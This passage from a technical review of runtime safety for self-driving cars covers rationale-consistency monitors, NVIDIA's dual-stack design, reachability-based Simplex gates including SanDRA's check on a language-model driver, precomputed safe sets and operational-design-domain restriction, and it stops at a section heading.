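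These cases are favourable because people had already removed the bad rationales, which made up a third of this collection. Nobody does that on the road. The rationale and the path come from the same model looking at the same images, so one mistake can make both wrong while they still agree. In one scene, Alpamayo's rationale was to "nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" with another car coming the other way. A path that did this would agree perfectly with the rationale. Similarly, if the model misses a cyclist, it will leave the cyclist out of its rationale and plan a path as if the cyclist weren't there.

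A mismatch between the path and the written reasoning also doesn't show which is wrong. The path may be good and the description poor. Yu and colleagues cite *VLADriveBench*, a 2026 study that found that the written reasoning influences the path in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in another model, ORION. The text from a model like ORION is therefore closer to a commentary on the driving than a plan for it.

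A consistency check is still useful as one signal among several. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. SelfOracle, the image-based alarm, flagged at most 3 of the 9 in the same scenes, but nine cases are very few, and Yu and colleagues had to adapt SelfOracle to a new simulator. A monitor needs information from outside the model, such as from the separate detector in AutoAgent0, to catch errors that the rationale and path share. Yu and colleagues also did not connect their monitor to a fallback, so nobody knows how much safer it would make the driving.

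### NVIDIA's two stacks

The systems above exist only in simulation. NVIDIA is putting a related idea into cars, but has said much more about the design than about how well it works.

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA uses the classical system for redundancy and guardrails. eWeek's *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking* identifies the AI system beside it as Alpamayo, but NVIDIA describes it only as an end-to-end system. Alpamayo 2 Super is mainly a tool for developers, who can use it to label data, critique other models' driving, or train smaller models that fit on a car's computer.

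It is less clear how the car chooses between Alpamayo and the classical driving software. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" alongside them as part of the full system. The name suggests that this component makes the choice. It could estimate how well Alpamayo is likely to do, check Alpamayo's path against rules, or compare that path with one from the classical system, and each method would fail in different ways. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions only that the company pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". It does not define the checks or report how often the car switches systems.

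The classical side could also be either a set of rule-based functions or a complete planner. Self Driving Cars 360 describes the guardrails as rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind spot monitoring. Functions like these can stop a car or alert its driver, but they can't take over a merge. If they are the AI system's only backup, the closest experiment is the second row of AutoAgent0's table, where braking prevented most collisions but left many cars short of their destination. A complete classical planner could keep driving, as SafetyNet's did.

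NVIDIA's published figures for Alpamayo 2 Super do not fill this gap. In 913 reconstructed scenes, the model got a driving score of 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for a version of Alpamayo 1.5. That score is for the model alone, without a classical system to correct it. The CLA's top safety rating doesn't fill the gap either. NVIDIA says the car's active safety features contributed to the rating, but a rating of those features doesn't measure how well the car chooses between the learned model and the classical system.

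Road testing will be slow to produce evidence about the combination. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues put the standard to prove at around one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. Establishing even the easier end of that range with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or more than three years of non-stop driving by 1,000 cars. They therefore propose combining road tests with simulation and monitoring of cars already sold. For a system with a gate, the simulations would have to include the switching, since a model and a fallback that each do well in separate tests can still fail at the handover.

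## Switching by reachable sets: a model race car and full-size vehicles

A gate based on reachable sets calculates everywhere the learned policy's next command could take the car, and switches to the fallback if a collision is possible. The calculation uses only the command and the car's physics, so it works for any policy and needs no estimate of how well the policy drives. A reachable set covers all possible futures within stated limits, whereas counterfactual worlds sample only a few. The strength of the guarantee depends on those limits and on what the car does after the switch.

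### One second of possible futures in 25 milliseconds

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested such a gate on the F1/10, an open-source, one-tenth-scale race car. Its controller picks a steering angle 20 times a second while the car holds a set speed of up to 1.5 m/s. The learned controller was DAVE-2, the camera-based network also used in the SelfOracle tests. Here it had learned to imitate a conventional controller that follows the centre of the track.

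For each command, the gate works as follows:

1. It assumes that the car holds the command for 1 second, and divides that second into ten steps.
2. For each step, it draws a box around every position the car could be in.
3. It draws similar boxes for each opponent, assuming that the opponent keeps its speed and direction.
4. It checks whether any of the car's boxes touches an obstacle, a track wall or an opponent's box.
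5. It halves the time step and repeats the calculation until the 25 milliseconds run out.

If R is the car's reachable set, O the set of obstacles and walls, and R₁ to R_N the opponents' sets, the command passes when

R ∩ (O ∪ R₁ ∪ … ∪ R_N) = ∅

The boxes always cover the whole reachable set, so if the model is right, a command that passes is safe for that second, however coarse the boxes are. Coarse boxes can touch a wall that the car would have missed, and smaller time steps reduce these false alarms. Each halving of the time step doubles the number of boxes and roughly doubles the computing time, so the program stops when it estimates that another round would not finish in time. In simulation, it completed about five rounds, the last with 160 boxes, and exceeded its 25-millisecond limit in just under 3% of checks. On the race car's own small computer, it almost never exceeded the limit.

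When a command fails a check, a gap-following controller takes over. It steers towards the widest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if anything comes within half a metre. The learned policy regains control once its commands pass 30 checks in a row, which takes 1.5 seconds.

### Races with and without the gate

Musau and colleagues simulated the vision network at 1.5 m/s on a track without obstacles, in five one-minute runs per setting. Without the gate, it crashed in every run. With the gate, it crashed in 60% of runs in the setting marked as having 2 opponents and in none in the setting marked 3. (Elsewhere they mention two or three vehicles in total, so these labels may include the car itself.)

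Oddly, the gate did better in heavier traffic, with three crashes in five runs in the smaller field and none in five in the larger one. That difference could easily be chance, but across all the vision network's settings there were 12 crashes in 30 runs in the smaller field and none in 30 in the larger one. Musau and colleagues do not explain this. Five runs without a crash are also weak evidence, since they are consistent with a true crash rate of up to 45%.

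They tested two conventional controllers in the same way: a path follower that keeps to the centre line and a faster version of the gap follower. Each controller drove in 12 settings, covering every combination of two field sizes, three speeds, and a track with or without obstacles.

| Controller | Runs with a crash, no gate | Runs with a crash, with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
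| Vision network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The gate made the gap follower worse. With the gate on, the gap follower crashed ten times, all at a set speed of 0.5 m/s with 2 opponents, where its crash rate rose from 0% to 100% both with and without obstacles. The gap follower tends to drive close to walls and other cars, so only about 18% of its commands passed the check in these runs and the fallback did most of the driving. In the failure-rate formula, p_F is higher here than the policy's own failure rate. One possible cause is that the fallback is slower than the opponents, which drove at 0.5 m/s and may have run into it. But the same fallback caused no crashes when the gap follower's set speed was higher, so that can't be the whole explanation. The share of passed commands hardly varied from run to run, which suggests that the crashes were much alike.

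Much of the improvement comes from a slow conventional controller doing most of the driving. At 1.5 m/s without obstacles, only 30% of the vision network's commands passed in the smaller field and 38% in the larger one, so the network is unlikely to have driven more of the time than that.

### Why the guarantee was conditional

Musau and colleagues describe their reachability algorithm as having provable guarantees, but acknowledge that the complete system has none. Nobody had verified the fallback controller, and the algorithm proves only that the car will not collide within the next second if the opponents move as predicted. An opponent that brakes hard from 0.5 m/s can end up nearly half a metre from its predicted position, about the length of the race car's wheelbase.

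The gate also doesn't check what the car does after a command fails. A command passes only if the car could hold it for a second without hitting anything. If the next command fails, the car switches to the gap follower, whose path nobody has checked. Even if the car held the old command instead, it might end the second in an *inevitable collision state*, from which every possible path leads to a crash.

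In later experiments, Musau and colleagues removed all the collisions by making the horizon much longer, but the fallback then drove far more of the time. The reachable set grows as the horizon lengthens, and it grows faster when the car's dynamics or position are less certain. When they allowed for a 40% error in the constants describing the car's motor and acceleration, the network's share of the driving fell from 80% to 37%. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the share fell from 77% to 18%, and the typical area of the reachable set grew almost sixtyfold.

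### Always keeping a checked way out

A stronger guarantee is possible if the car always keeps a checked manoeuvre that ends somewhere safe, as Sinha and colleagues' planner did in case its camera failed. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, describe a planner that checks such a manoeuvre ten times a second. Each candidate path consists of the planner's intended motion for the next 0.1 seconds, followed by a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking to a stop. The car starts on the path only if both parts avoid everywhere that other road users could be. Otherwise the planner tries a more cautious path, and if none passes, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory checked one step earlier.

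Suppose a car is following a van and the policy outputs a command to accelerate. The gate checks "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake" against every way the van could brake. The plan passes, so the car accelerates. At the next step, "accelerate for another 0.1 seconds, then brake" fails because the gap has become too small, so the car brakes as planned in the previous step. This works even if the van brakes at that moment, because the earlier check allowed for it.

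The proof uses induction to show that at every step k, the car has a checked trajectory from its present state to a safe one.

- At the start, the car is parked somewhere safe, and its checked trajectory is to stay there.
- Suppose the claim holds at step k. If a new path passes, the car carries out the first part, and the fail-safe part becomes its checked trajectory for step k + 1.
- If no new path passes, the car carries out the next piece of the old trajectory. The rest of that trajectory is still checked, so the claim again holds at step k + 1.

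This argument doesn't depend on the learned policy, so nothing about the policy has to be proved. It does assume that other road users stay within their predicted sets, that the sensors report those road users correctly, and that the car follows its trajectory within the tolerance the check allowed.

The final state must also stay safe. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, define a safe state as one from which a collision-free trajectory leads to another safe state. One example is standing still in a lane behind a vehicle that has stopped. Another is following a moving vehicle at no less than the distance

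d = v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f) + v·δ

where v is the car's speed, a its braking rate and δ its reaction time, and v_f and a_f are the speed and braking rate of the vehicle in front. If both travel at 20 m/s, the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the vehicle in front at 8, and the reaction time is 0.4 seconds, then d is 33.3 − 25 + 8, or about 16 metres. A car on a motorway can therefore end its fail-safe trajectory by settling in behind another vehicle, and does not have to stop in a live lane. A stop is not always safe anyway. Orzechowski and colleagues point out that a car merging into or crossing other traffic can't count a full stop as a safe state and must leave enough time for the vehicles it cuts in front of.

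Gentle fail-safe braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the system has to predict traffic further ahead. Orzechowski and colleagues assume that other vehicles can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in any direction. After t seconds, such a vehicle could be up to ½ × 10 × t² metres from where it would have been at constant speed, before accounting for the limits set by lanes and maximum speeds.

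| Braking from 9 m/s | Time to stop | Possible departure of another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 4.5 s | 101 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2.25 s | 25 m |
| 8 m/s² | 1.1 s | 6 m |

They chose 4 m/s² as a compromise, because the car would reject many more of its intended paths if it braked more gently, and harder braking would be rougher on passengers whenever the car used the fail-safe trajectory.

### The Black-Box Simplex theorem

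Mehmood and colleagues turned the same argument into a theorem about the Simplex architecture. The vehicle moves in steps:

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ, wᵢ)

Here x is the vehicle's state, u the command and w a disturbance such as wind. A sequence of commands is *permanently safe* if the vehicle can carry it out and then repeat the last command forever, with every later state satisfying the safety constraints whatever the disturbances. The decision module always stores one sequence, and the module is *correct* if it replaces that sequence only with another permanently safe one.

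The safety theorem guarantees that if the vehicle starts with a permanently safe sequence and the decision module is correct, the vehicle stays safe whatever the two controllers output. This holds because the first sequence is permanently safe, each replacement is too, and the unused part of a permanently safe sequence is still permanently safe.

The fallback controller can even be another neural network, because the decision module rejects any bad sequence it proposes. If a controller crashes or a check takes too long, the vehicle keeps following the stored sequence.

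A decision module that rejects every new sequence is safe, and so correct by this definition, but its car stays parked. Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which gives the conditions under which the learned policy drives all the time. Each of the policy's commands must leave the vehicle recoverable, the fallback must find a permanently safe sequence whenever one exists that starts with that command, and the decision module must accept every such sequence. A real system will not fully meet the last two conditions, and each shortfall causes false alarms.

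For a car, they suggest a sequence that steers to the side of the road and stops, though their own case studies used simulated robots and F-16 aircraft. Most of the difficulty is in satisfying the word "correct" in the theorem. To verify that a sequence is permanently safe, the decision module needs an accurate model of the car on the current road surface and some limit on what other drivers might do to a stopped car.

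### What other drivers may do

A gate that allowed for every physically possible movement of other vehicles would hardly ever let a car drive beside one. A vehicle that can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s² crosses a 3.5-metre lane in about 0.8 seconds. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020) therefore aims for *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. The method adds a safety layer to existing planners, which checks each intended path for legal safety and supplies a fallback when the situation becomes critical. The paper demonstrates it in critical urban situations.

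The guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light or swerves into the car's lane without leaving room. The prediction has to rely on quite specific rules. Pek and Althoff assume that other vehicles have a known maximum acceleration, keep a safe distance, stop accelerating at a set top speed, don't reverse, change lanes only into one going the same way, and don't speed up while another vehicle is overtaking them. Developers can drop any of these assumptions, but the predicted sets then grow and the car has fewer safe states. Orzechowski and colleagues compromise by letting other vehicles exceed the speed limit by up to 10%.

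They also leave out hidden vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because they hold the driver behind responsible for a rear-end collision unless the car has cut in too closely. The car could therefore be hit from behind after an emergency stop and still count as legally safe. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but a passenger may care more about avoiding the collision than about who is at fault.

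Reachable sets can also account for road users that the car cannot see. Orzechowski and colleagues place an imaginary vehicle at each edge of the sensors' view from which traffic could reach the car's path, and allow it any speed from zero to 10% above the limit. In one simulated junction, a container hides the main road until the car is about 2 metres from merging. Without the imaginary vehicle, the car approaches at full speed for 2.1 seconds, sees a vehicle coming and brakes too late, whereas with it the car slows early and stops in time. If no vehicle had been coming, the car could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

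This covers a vehicle hidden behind a container, but not one in plain view that the detector misses. The simulations assumed perfect perception within 50 metres, so they did not test missed detections.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) had already demonstrated online verification on a full-size car in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. These drives show that the method works on a real vehicle, but they are far too few to test its assumptions about other drivers.

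### SanDRA: checking a language model's decisions

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, October 2025) uses a language model as the learned policy. The model reads a description of the traffic and ranks three manoeuvres, each combining a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, left or right). SanDRA translates each manoeuvre into a logical formula. For example, "decelerate and stay in lane" means that the car decelerates at more than 0.2 m/s² and remains in its lane throughout the planning period.

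SanDRA then calculates the states that the car can reach while obeying the formula φ and avoiding everyone else's predicted set. The manoeuvre passes if some states remain at every time step k up to the horizon h:

R_k(φ) ≠ ∅ for k = 0, …, h

The car carries out the first manoeuvre in the ranking that passes, or a fail-safe trajectory if none does. At one German junction, a user had told the model to "drive faster", and its first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. This failed because the vehicle ahead left the reachable set empty after 2.4 seconds. The second choice also failed, but the third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed. When Lin and colleagues added traffic rules to the formula, the third choice failed too. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids without a reason, so the car used the fail-safe trajectory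 and stopped.

Lin and colleagues also compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal safety check, on a simulated motorway. They ran each version 30 times in each of three settings.

| System | Collision-free, 4 lanes, lighter traffic | Collision-free, 4 lanes, dense traffic | Collision-free, 5 lanes, dense traffic | Time under the fail-safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93% | 53% | 77% | – |
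| SanDRA, one predicted path per vehicle | 83% | 73% | 83% | About 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 97% | 100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, predicted sets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4–8% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 26–27% |

The best evidence for using sets comes from the dense four-lane traffic. The car crashed in 8 of 30 runs with one predicted path per vehicle and in none with sets, although the fail-safe was active for about the same share of the time. Adding traffic rules to the sets prevented no further collisions and made the car slower. In the lighter traffic, it covered 86 metres per run instead of 114. Many runs started with the car closer to the vehicle ahead than the rules permit, so it had to brake first.

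Each run lasted only 6 seconds, so the 90 collision-free runs with reachable sets but no traffic rules add up to nine minutes of driving. The runs came from ten random starting configurations, each repeated three times. The simulated drivers followed the IDM, which fits the guarantee's assumption that other drivers behave reasonably.

SanDRA's check has a weakness that the race car's did not have. Both checks use a set at least as large as the true reachable set. For the race car, this makes the check more cautious, because a larger set is more likely to touch an obstacle. SanDRA passes a manoeuvre if the set is *not* empty, and a set that is too large may contain states that the real car cannot reach. A pass therefore doesn't prove that the car can carry out the manoeuvre. The guarantee has to come from the fail-safe trajectory, but the motorway simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin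 and colleagues used a stronger version of its ordinary slowing action.

The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average. The language model was much slower, as in AutoAgent0. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to rank the manoeuvres, and a small Qwen3 model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations in random order, without a language model, was faster than waiting for the model's answer, so it would find a safe manoeuvre sooner, though not necessarily a sensible one.

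### A neural network that calculates the sets

More precise reachable sets can take far longer to compute. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (December 2025), Fan, He and colleagues used a conventional tool called NNV, which took 10.25 seconds to move one vehicle's set forward by a single step. They trained a neural network on a million of NNV's results to predict the ranges of possible positions, speeds and headings at the next step from those at the current one. The network took 0.099 seconds per step, about a hundredth of the time.

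The network's safety verdict matched NNV's in all 200 random situations tested, 100 with one vehicle and 100 with two. This is consistent with a wrong verdict in up to about 1.5% of situations, which is a high rate for a gate that checks several times a second.

With the faster network, the method also can no longer prove that a command is safe. In the one-vehicle tests, the network's set covered 98.6% of the area of NNV's set after one step and 95.1% after five. If the only possible collision lies in the part the network misses, the gate will pass a dangerous command. This is unlikely in a random situation, where most commands are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, but it would happen more often with a policy that drives close to other vehicles. The network also works only for a vehicle with the mass and tyres it was trained on, so it would need retraining for a heavily loaded car.

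Five steps still take about half a second for one vehicle, compared with 25 milliseconds for the race car and 33 for SanDRA. Those systems save time by using simpler shapes or a simpler model of the car, and their sets still cover every state that the model allows. Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar approach for full-size vehicles. Their method quickly produces a cautious result from a coarse model, then refines it if there is time left. This is especially useful in traffic, where computation varies with the number of vehicles nearby. Running out of time causes a false alarm at worst, whereas an error in the neural network can cause the system to miss a real danger.

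### Safe regions worked out before the drive

Another way to save time is to do the hard calculation in advance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues did this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (October 2026) for a small wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They first found a core region close to the path in which the fallback controller always steadies the robot. They then divided the surrounding states into small cells. A cell counts as safe if, from every state in it, the fallback brings the robot into the core region without straying more than 1 metre from the path. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback controller.

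The safe region depends on how sharply the path bends, so they calculated a separate region A_k for each range of curvature k. During the drive, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the states that are safe for all the relevant ranges:

A_now = the intersection of A_k over the curvatures that may occur during the recovery

A single region that had to work for every possible bend would be smaller, so the gate would take control from the learned policy sooner. The robot also had two fallback controllers. It can start its recovery with the slower one, which can recover from more states, and finish with the faster one, which returns to the path sooner. The learned policy resumes control once the robot is well inside the core region, without the fixed waiting time that the race car needed.

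A check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, and the robot had 50 milliseconds for each decision. In 4,000 simulated runs with a deliberate steering fault, predicting the robot's state one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep it within 1 metre of the path, as the theory required.

On the real robot, one step was nowhere near enough. In one configuration, it strayed more than 11 metres from the path. With ten steps, there were still three violations, all with the version that switched between the two fallbacks. Only a prediction of 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, prevented violations in every configuration, and the largest deviation was then 0.68 metres. With 12 steps, the system also supervised a neural network trained to imitate a human operator. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres, and the fallback took over about once per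 run, for about a second at most. (These figures leave out switches at the start and end of each run.)

The extra steps were necessary because the model leaves out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues found how many were needed by trial on this robot, so the proof does not cover that number, and they propose adding the missing effects to the model. The robot also had no traffic to avoid, so two numbers, its sideways and heading errors, were enough to describe its state. A car in traffic would need several more numbers for each nearby vehicle.

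## Restricting where and when the car may drive itself

Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot could look up at any moment whether its fallback controller could still steady it. The same kind of calculation can set limits on a full-size vehicle, again without evaluating the learned policy. It can rule out particular states, such as drifting too close to the edge of the lane, or whole conditions, such as motorway driving in thick fog.

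### Calculating the permissible states in advance

Kojchev, Klintberg and Fredriksson (2020), in *A Safety Monitoring Concept for Fully Automated Driving*, worked out such limits for a truck. They start from a controller simple enough to analyse, which steers back towards the lane centre in proportion to the truck's position and heading errors. While this controller drives, the truck's state x changes from one step to the next as follows:

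x(k+1) = A·x(k) + E·w(k), with w(k) in W

The matrix A describes the truck and the controller together, and E describes how disturbances affect them. W contains every disturbance up to a chosen bound. It covers changes in the road's curvature, and it can also cover errors in the model and in the estimated position. Let C be the set of safe states, such as those in which the truck is within its lane. The *one-step backward reachable set* of any set X is

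Pre(X) = { x : A·x + E·w is in X for every w in W }

Applying this repeatedly, starting from C, gives

S₀ = C, and Sᵢ₊₁ = Pre(Sᵢ) ∩ C

After N rounds, S_N contains every state from which the controller keeps the truck inside C for N steps, whatever the disturbances. Kojchev and colleagues call this the set of permissible states. It leaves out states that only a better controller could recover from, because the calculation covers only this controller.

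This slow part happens before the drive. On the road, the monitor calculates every state that the proposed command could lead to at the next step:

use the proposed command if all of those states are in S_N; otherwise start the evasive manoeuvre

The monitor also rejects the command if another road user's predicted movement enters C.

Suppose a vehicle may stray up to 0.6 metres from the lane centre. Its fallback holds a straight course and stops within four steps, and wind can push the vehicle sideways by up to γ metres per step. Four gusts in the same direction could move it up to 4γ metres, so the vehicle must stay within 0.6 − 4γ metres of the centre while the policy is driving. In light wind, with γ = 0.05, that limit is 0.4 metres. If the vehicle is 0.25 metres from the centre and the policy's command would take it to 0.3, the wind could push it to 0.35 at most. This is within the limit,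 so the vehicle may follow the command.

### Shrinking the set when conditions get worse

Wind, slippery surfaces and poor position estimates can all make the disturbances larger than the engineers assumed. Recalculating the set on the road would take too long, so Kojchev and colleagues work out beforehand how far each of its boundaries moves when the bound on the disturbances changes:

S = { x : Q·x ≤ r + (∂r/∂γ)·Δγ }

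Each row of Q and r describes one flat boundary of the set. A larger disturbance moves the boundaries inwards without tilting them, so the update takes only a multiplication and an addition. In the wind example, the derivative is −4, and the limit becomes 0.4 − 4Δγ. But boundaries that don't limit the set in calm conditions can start to limit it in rough ones, so the software has to keep some that look redundant.

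The monitor also calculates how far the set can shrink before the next predicted state falls outside it. If conditions require the set to shrink further than that, the evasive manoeuvre starts.

This is sensible, but the proof of safety doesn't cover a sudden change. Suppose the wind doubles to γ = 0.1 when the vehicle is at 0.25 metres. The permissible limit drops to 0.2 metres, so the vehicle is already past it. Even if it switches to the fallback immediately, four full gusts could carry it to 0.65 metres, which is outside its lane. The fallback was safe from that position only under the old bound. A cautious designer would therefore use a bound that also covers the worst change likely during one stop, although this makes the set smaller in calm weather.

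### A truck that steers wrongly in a bend

Kojchev and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation of a 13.6-metre truck with a semi-trailer, travelling at a constant 70 km/h along 1,100 metres of road with no other traffic. The lane was 3.75 metres wide, and the road had a curve with a radius of 400 metres between two straights. The researchers deliberately gave the truck steering commands in the wrong coordinate system, so that it would steer out of its lane in the curve. The monitor detected when the predicted states left the permissible set, and the truck braked at 3.3 m/s² until it stopped.

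The simulation shows that the monitor can detect a steering error in time to act, but it is less clear whether the evasive manoeuvre was safe. The permissible set was calculated for a controller that follows the lane, while the manoeuvre set the steering angle to zero and braked in a straight line. Stopping this way from 70 km/h takes about 57 metres. If the whole stop happens in the curve, the truck ends up about 57²/(2 × 400), or 4.1 metres, from the line it was following, which is more than the width of the lane. Kojchev and colleagues leave the choice of manoeuvre to future work, and suggest stopping on the shoulder or calculating a separate safe set for each of several manoeuvres.

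The monitor also looked only one simulation step ahead, which is 0.1 metres or about five milliseconds at that speed. Real brakes take much longer to respond. Partly because of such delays, Jäger and colleagues' robot had to look much further ahead on real ground than in simulation.

Traffic would make the method harder to use. The truck's state includes its position in the lane and the road's curvature, but not the distance to the vehicle ahead. Adding that distance and the other vehicle's speed makes the set larger and slower to calculate, and C then has to move with the traffic. Kojchev and colleagues propose using real recordings to define reasonable behaviour for other drivers, then proving that the guarantee holds at the limits of that behaviour, but they have not done so. The test also did not include a learned policy, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt a good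 one.

### From permissible states to permitted conditions

The method restricts the vehicle's states but not the conditions in which it drives, so it doesn't yet limit the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions that the system is designed for. In a gale, the truck's monitor would shrink the permissible set until hardly any command passed, but the method has no check that would keep the truck from setting out.

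Kojchev and colleagues stop there, but the further step is short. Let S(c) be the permissible set under conditions c, such as a certain wind, visibility and road surface. Let D be the range of states that the vehicle needs for ordinary driving. Then

permitted conditions = { c : D is contained in S(c) }

In the wind example, suppose the vehicle normally wanders up to 0.2 metres from the lane centre. The permissible limit of 0.6 − 4γ must then be at least 0.2, so γ can be at most 0.1. In stronger wind, some states are still permissible, but too few for the vehicle to drive normally, so it should stay parked.

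A stopping rule shows how this works for visibility. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a can stop within a visible distance d if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ a·(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With a reaction time of t = 0.5 s and a braking deceleration of a = 4 m/s², the car can drive at up to 20 m/s when visibility is 60 metres, because it covers 10 metres while reacting and 50 while braking. When visibility is 30 metres, it can drive at up to about 13.6 m/s. Halving the visibility reduces the speed by only about a third because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

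| Available braking | Top speed with 60 m visibility | Top speed with 30 m visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (good tyres, dry road) | 27.2 m/s (98 km/h) | 18.3 m/s (66 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 20.0 m/s (72 km/h) | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) |
| 2 m/s² (packed snow) | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) | 10.0 m/s (36 km/h) |

So far this is another limit on states, because the car can always comply by slowing down. It becomes a limit on conditions once the developers set a minimum speed. If they consider anything below 60 km/h dangerous on a motorway, the car needs about 43 metres of visibility with braking of 4 m/s², or about 78 metres with 2 m/s². With less visibility, the car cannot drive both slowly enough to stop in time and fast enough for the traffic, so it may not drive itself on the motorway.

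The example also shows a weakness in writing an ODD as a list of separate limits, as Shakeri does. Visibility of 50 metres is enough on the wet road but not on the snowy one. A single visibility limit of 78 metres would keep the car off many roads it could handle, while a lower limit would allow it onto snow where it can't stop in time.

In this rule, d must be the distance at which the car reliably detects an obstacle. For a dark tyre lying on the road, that may be much shorter than the distance at which a person could see a lorry. The rule also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If two such cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, each must stop within half the visible distance, so 60 metres of visibility allows a speed of 13.6 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

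Conditions can change faster than the car can slow down. If a car travelling at 20 m/s enters a fog bank that cuts visibility from 60 to 30 metres, it needs about 2.1 seconds and 37 metres, including reaction time, to slow to 13.6 m/s, the highest speed at which it can stop for an obstacle at the edge of its view. The restriction must therefore take effect before the car reaches the fog, which requires a forecast, a warning from another car or a margin built into the limit.

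A margin is also useful for reopening a road to self-driving. If the car stops driving itself when visibility falls below 43 metres and resumes at 43, patchy fog could make it switch back and forth, as a gate without a dwell time can. The car could instead wait to resume until visibility reaches, say, 60 metres.

### Basing the limit on what still works

A fault in the car can have the same effect as fog. If the long-range sensor fails and the remaining ones detect obstacles only up to 30 metres away, the car in the example can no longer drive safely at 20 m/s. It could still use ordinary city streets at 13.6 m/s instead of stopping immediately, which would be dangerous in some places.

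Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposes changing the ODD during the drive according to what the system can still do. Colwell and four co-authors presented the idea at a conference in 2018. They call the remaining part of the ODD a *restricted operational domain*. Their example, too, is a sensor failure that shortens the detection range. The car may be able to finish its journey within the restricted domain, at a lower speed or on other roads.

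Colwell built a proof of concept to show that the design is viable, which brought Waterloo's research vehicle closer to driving without human supervision. It is evidence that a car's software can manage such a changing limit, but little evidence of how many crashes that would prevent. The method also depends on the car detecting its own faults. A complete sensor failure is easy to detect, but a sensor with a dirty lens may still report normal operation.

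In 2019, Koopman and colleagues made a related proposal to divide an ODD into many small ones, each with its own driving rules. One might cover driving at 50 km/h on a dry road, and another might cover slower, more careful driving on ice. Each cell of the speed table could serve as one of these small ODDs.

### No driving without a way to stop

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (May 2026), Brettin, Salem and colleagues examine what happens when a person driving a car remotely over a mobile network loses the connection. In their main example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD, and a remote operator drives it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't stop the car. The automated system can't be relied on either, because it isn't designed to work there.

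They conclude that remote driving should be allowed only where the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, the controlled stop described earlier, without the connection:

remote driving permitted = conditions in which the operator can drive, and the on-board system can bring the car to an acceptable stop

Nobody can guarantee a mobile connection, because it depends on masts and traffic that the car's maker doesn't control. Under this rule, the maker instead has to prove something about the on-board stopping system, which is hard but possible.

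Brettin and colleagues think the stopping system has to perceive its surroundings and choose where to stop, because simply braking is not good enough. In an earlier study, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked in a straight line with a human driver behind it. A rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a person would. Brettin and colleagues admit that the stopping system is in effect a fully automated driver, since nobody is there to take over. But it only has to reach a stop, not complete a journey.

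The paper gives an example but no experiment. The example is a motorway with an 80 km/h limit, where the automated system can drive only in dry weather, the remote operator and the stopping system can also handle rain, and nothing on board can handle snow. An authority could then permit the car there in summer but not in winter.

Brettin and colleagues write about remote operators, but the same rule makes sense for a learned policy. It requires a workable fallback in each set of conditions, just as a Simplex architecture requires one from each state. If the rule were applied strictly, a better policy wouldn't widen the ODD if the fallback stayed the same.

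Their analysis also covers a car that leaves its ODD without detecting that it has done so. The car keeps driving, perhaps quite well, but if a fault then occurs, stopping safely is a matter of luck. Restricting where the car may drive therefore helps only if the car can detect whether it is within those limits.

### Learning the limits in simulation

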